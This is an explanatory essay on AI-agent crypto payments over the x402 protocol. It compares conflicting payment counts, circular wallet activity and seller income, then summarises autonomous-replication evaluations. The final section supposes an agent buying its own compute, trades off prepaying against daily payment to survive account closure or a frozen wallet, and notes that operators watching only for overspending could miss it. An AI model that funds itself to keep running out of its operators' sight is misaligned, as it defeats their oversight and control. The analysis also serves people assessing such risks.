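In October 2026 Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, reported more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. In *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, Grigera Naón (2026) presents the figure as a sign that commerce between agents is maturing quickly. Five weeks earlier, Hodge had counted 198.9 million payments worth about $52.7 million and concluded that most of the money didn't come from AI agents.

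Both can be right because they measure different things. Chainalysis counted payments, and its figure doesn't measure the number of users or the amount they spent, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*. Hodge looked at who was paying, and Hodge's total is higher because it includes two more blockchains, Solana and Polygon.

BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, a German report on the Chainalysis figures, says that more than 87 percent of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Even at ten cents each, those payments would total only about $12 million. A small number of larger payments can therefore make up most of the value. TFTC, a news site, reports from Chainalysis data that the share of the value from payments between 10 cents and $1 fell from 46 percent to 4 percent.

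Hodge tried to separate agents from other payers in two stages. The first removed payments from an address to itself, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and all payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This cut the total value by about half, to $25.62 million. The second stage applied two tests to the remaining payments. The loose test counted payers as agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required them to keep paying this way for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to pay more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the remaining value (about $1.9 million) on the loose test and 0.6 percent (about $154,000) on the strict one.

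These tests could miss a self-funding agent. If the agent bought all its model calls from one seller at a fixed price, both tests would treat it as an ordinary script. If it sold its own work to only nine customers, the first stage would also remove its income. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may undercount agents that use a single service.

Agents' spending through x402 looks small even on the loose test. Hodge puts this spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which seems to match the strict test. At $5 a day each, $11,000 a month would keep about 73 agents running. The loose test gives an average of about $120,000 a month, enough for about 800 agents.

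Ling and colleagues instead checked whether money ever left the payer's own group of wallets. Suppose somebody sends $1 to each of 100 wallets, has each wallet pay its dollar to a shop that the same person owns, and then returns the $100 to where it started. Doing this daily for a month creates 3,000 payments totaling $3,000, although the person still has the same $100 and nobody else has received anything. The facilitator pays the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all the payments they counted for about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each.

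Ling and colleagues found that 21 percent of the payments on Base, which carried 54 percent of the value, were fictitious in this sense. Another 64 percent stayed within a group of linked wallets. These may be genuine, because a company that manages wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern when its customers pay each other, but they aren't evidence of independent customers. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million total could have been independent demand, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that the researchers could name.

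The total value depends even more on what counts as an x402 payment. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the right technical form, and found that almost all the money in August 2026 went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. Ling and colleagues found that payments of this form on Base total $772 million. The total falls to $44.1 million if they count only payments that a known x402 facilitator relayed, even though this excludes less than 3 percent of the payments.

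| Count | Where | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Base | May 2025 to September 2026 | Over 138 million | |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon | From May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days in mid-2026 | 11.64 million | $639,049 |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

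The counts don't fully agree. If Base had carried 136.7 million payments by June and was adding more than 11 million a month, it should have passed 138 million well before September, so Chainalysis probably used narrower rules. After its own adjustments, Visa gives a much lower value of roughly $15.0 million since the launch in May 2025. But with Solana included, Ling and colleagues counted 186 million payments worth $53 million, which is close to Hodge's total.

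### Refilled wallets and small sellers

Chainalysis also found that people or agents are refilling wallets more often. Of the wallets that first received money in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6 percent received more within 30 days, compared with 89.3 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that users have moved beyond one-off trials, but it included only wallets that made payments on at least two different days, which excludes many one-off trials.

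A refill doesn't show that an agent is funding itself, because the money may come from its operator, and much of it probably does. BTC-ECHO reports that the median time between funding a wallet and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and Chainalysis concludes that people now set up wallets for particular tasks. An operator who puts $5 in a wallet for one job and adds another $5 for the next is using a budget in the ordinary way. If the refills were automatic, however, the agent could keep spending without any income, as it could on a model provider's account with automatic top-ups.

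The figures for sellers are more relevant to self-funding, since an agent has to sell something before it can buy its own computing. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's catalogue of services that accept x402. Its 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 payment addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime income was $3.96. There were 249 addresses that had earned at least $10, which would cover two days for an agent that costs $5 a day.

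Some sellers outside the catalogue may do better, but the average is still very low. In Jin and colleagues' 30-day sample, it works out at $7.58 per seller, while an agent that costs $5 a day needs $150 over the same period. The sample had 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers. Five sellers for every buyer would be strange in a normal market, and given what Ling and colleagues found, many of these "sellers" may be wallets that somebody created to move money in a circle.

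### Tests of whether models can do it alone

The payment records can't show whether a model could handle all these steps without help. Researchers have tested this separately in work on autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) is an early example by METR, then called ARC Evals. Its definition requires a system to make money and use it to get computing, install itself on new machines, improve itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails. METR built four agents, three using versions of GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a set of files. Harder tasks included setting up a language model on a rented server and using a fake email to steal the login details of a student who had agreed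 to take part.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one attempt at the fake email, an agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name as the target. METR concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but that its tests couldn't rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

None of METR's 12 tasks required an agent to earn money. For the two tasks that needed rented servers, METR supplied an account with Amazon's cloud service, so the agents didn't have to pass an identity check or pay a bill. METR did this partly because its agents often failed to create accounts with web services, and it wanted to see how they handled the other steps. Staff also overrode the models' refusals, because the study measured what the agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do.

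Models have become much better at this since then. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. AISI describes the tasks as simplified and keeps the details of its high-risk tests secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't easily tell how much harder a real attempt would be. It also says there is no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

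An agent's success rate on separate tasks can differ widely from its chance of completing a process that requires all of them. If an agent has to get through five steps and has an independent 60 percent chance at each, it completes all five about 8 percent of the time. With three tries at each step, its chance rises to about 72 percent. But a model that always succeeds at three steps and always fails at the other two also scores 60 percent, and it will never finish however often it tries. Identity checks may be a step that such an agent always fails, because an agent without a passport can't get one by applying again. A provider that has rejected three applications may also examine the fourth more closely.

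If a person completes the difficult step for an agent, the agent no longer has to do it. An operator who wants to know whether a particular agent could buy its own computing should therefore test it with the accounts and credentials it will have when deployed. An agent with a verified cloud account and a funded wallet starts with most of the steps already done.

### Keeping access after the purchase

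An agent that has bought computing still depends on the seller. The host can see how much processing the agent uses and where it sends data, even if it can't see what the agent is working on. A model provider can usually read the agent's requests. Either can close the account under its terms of service without going to court, and the agent would have trouble appealing, because an appeal may involve the identity check it avoided.

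An agent that pays for its server in advance can lose more money if the host closes its account, but it can keep running longer if its wallet is frozen. Suppose the server costs $5 a day. If the agent pays for 30 days and the host closes the account after 15, it may lose $75, whereas if it pays daily it loses at most $5. But if somebody freezes its wallet, an agent that pays daily stops within a day, while one that has paid for the month may have several weeks to earn money into another wallet. Buying each model call through x402 leaves almost no prepaid credit to lose, but the seller, the facilitator and the token's issuer must then all allow every call.

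The operator may get very little warning that this has happened. If an agent starts buying model calls elsewhere with its own money, the operator's bill goes down while the agent does the same amount of work. An operator who checks only for overspending would mistake the lower bill for an improvement.
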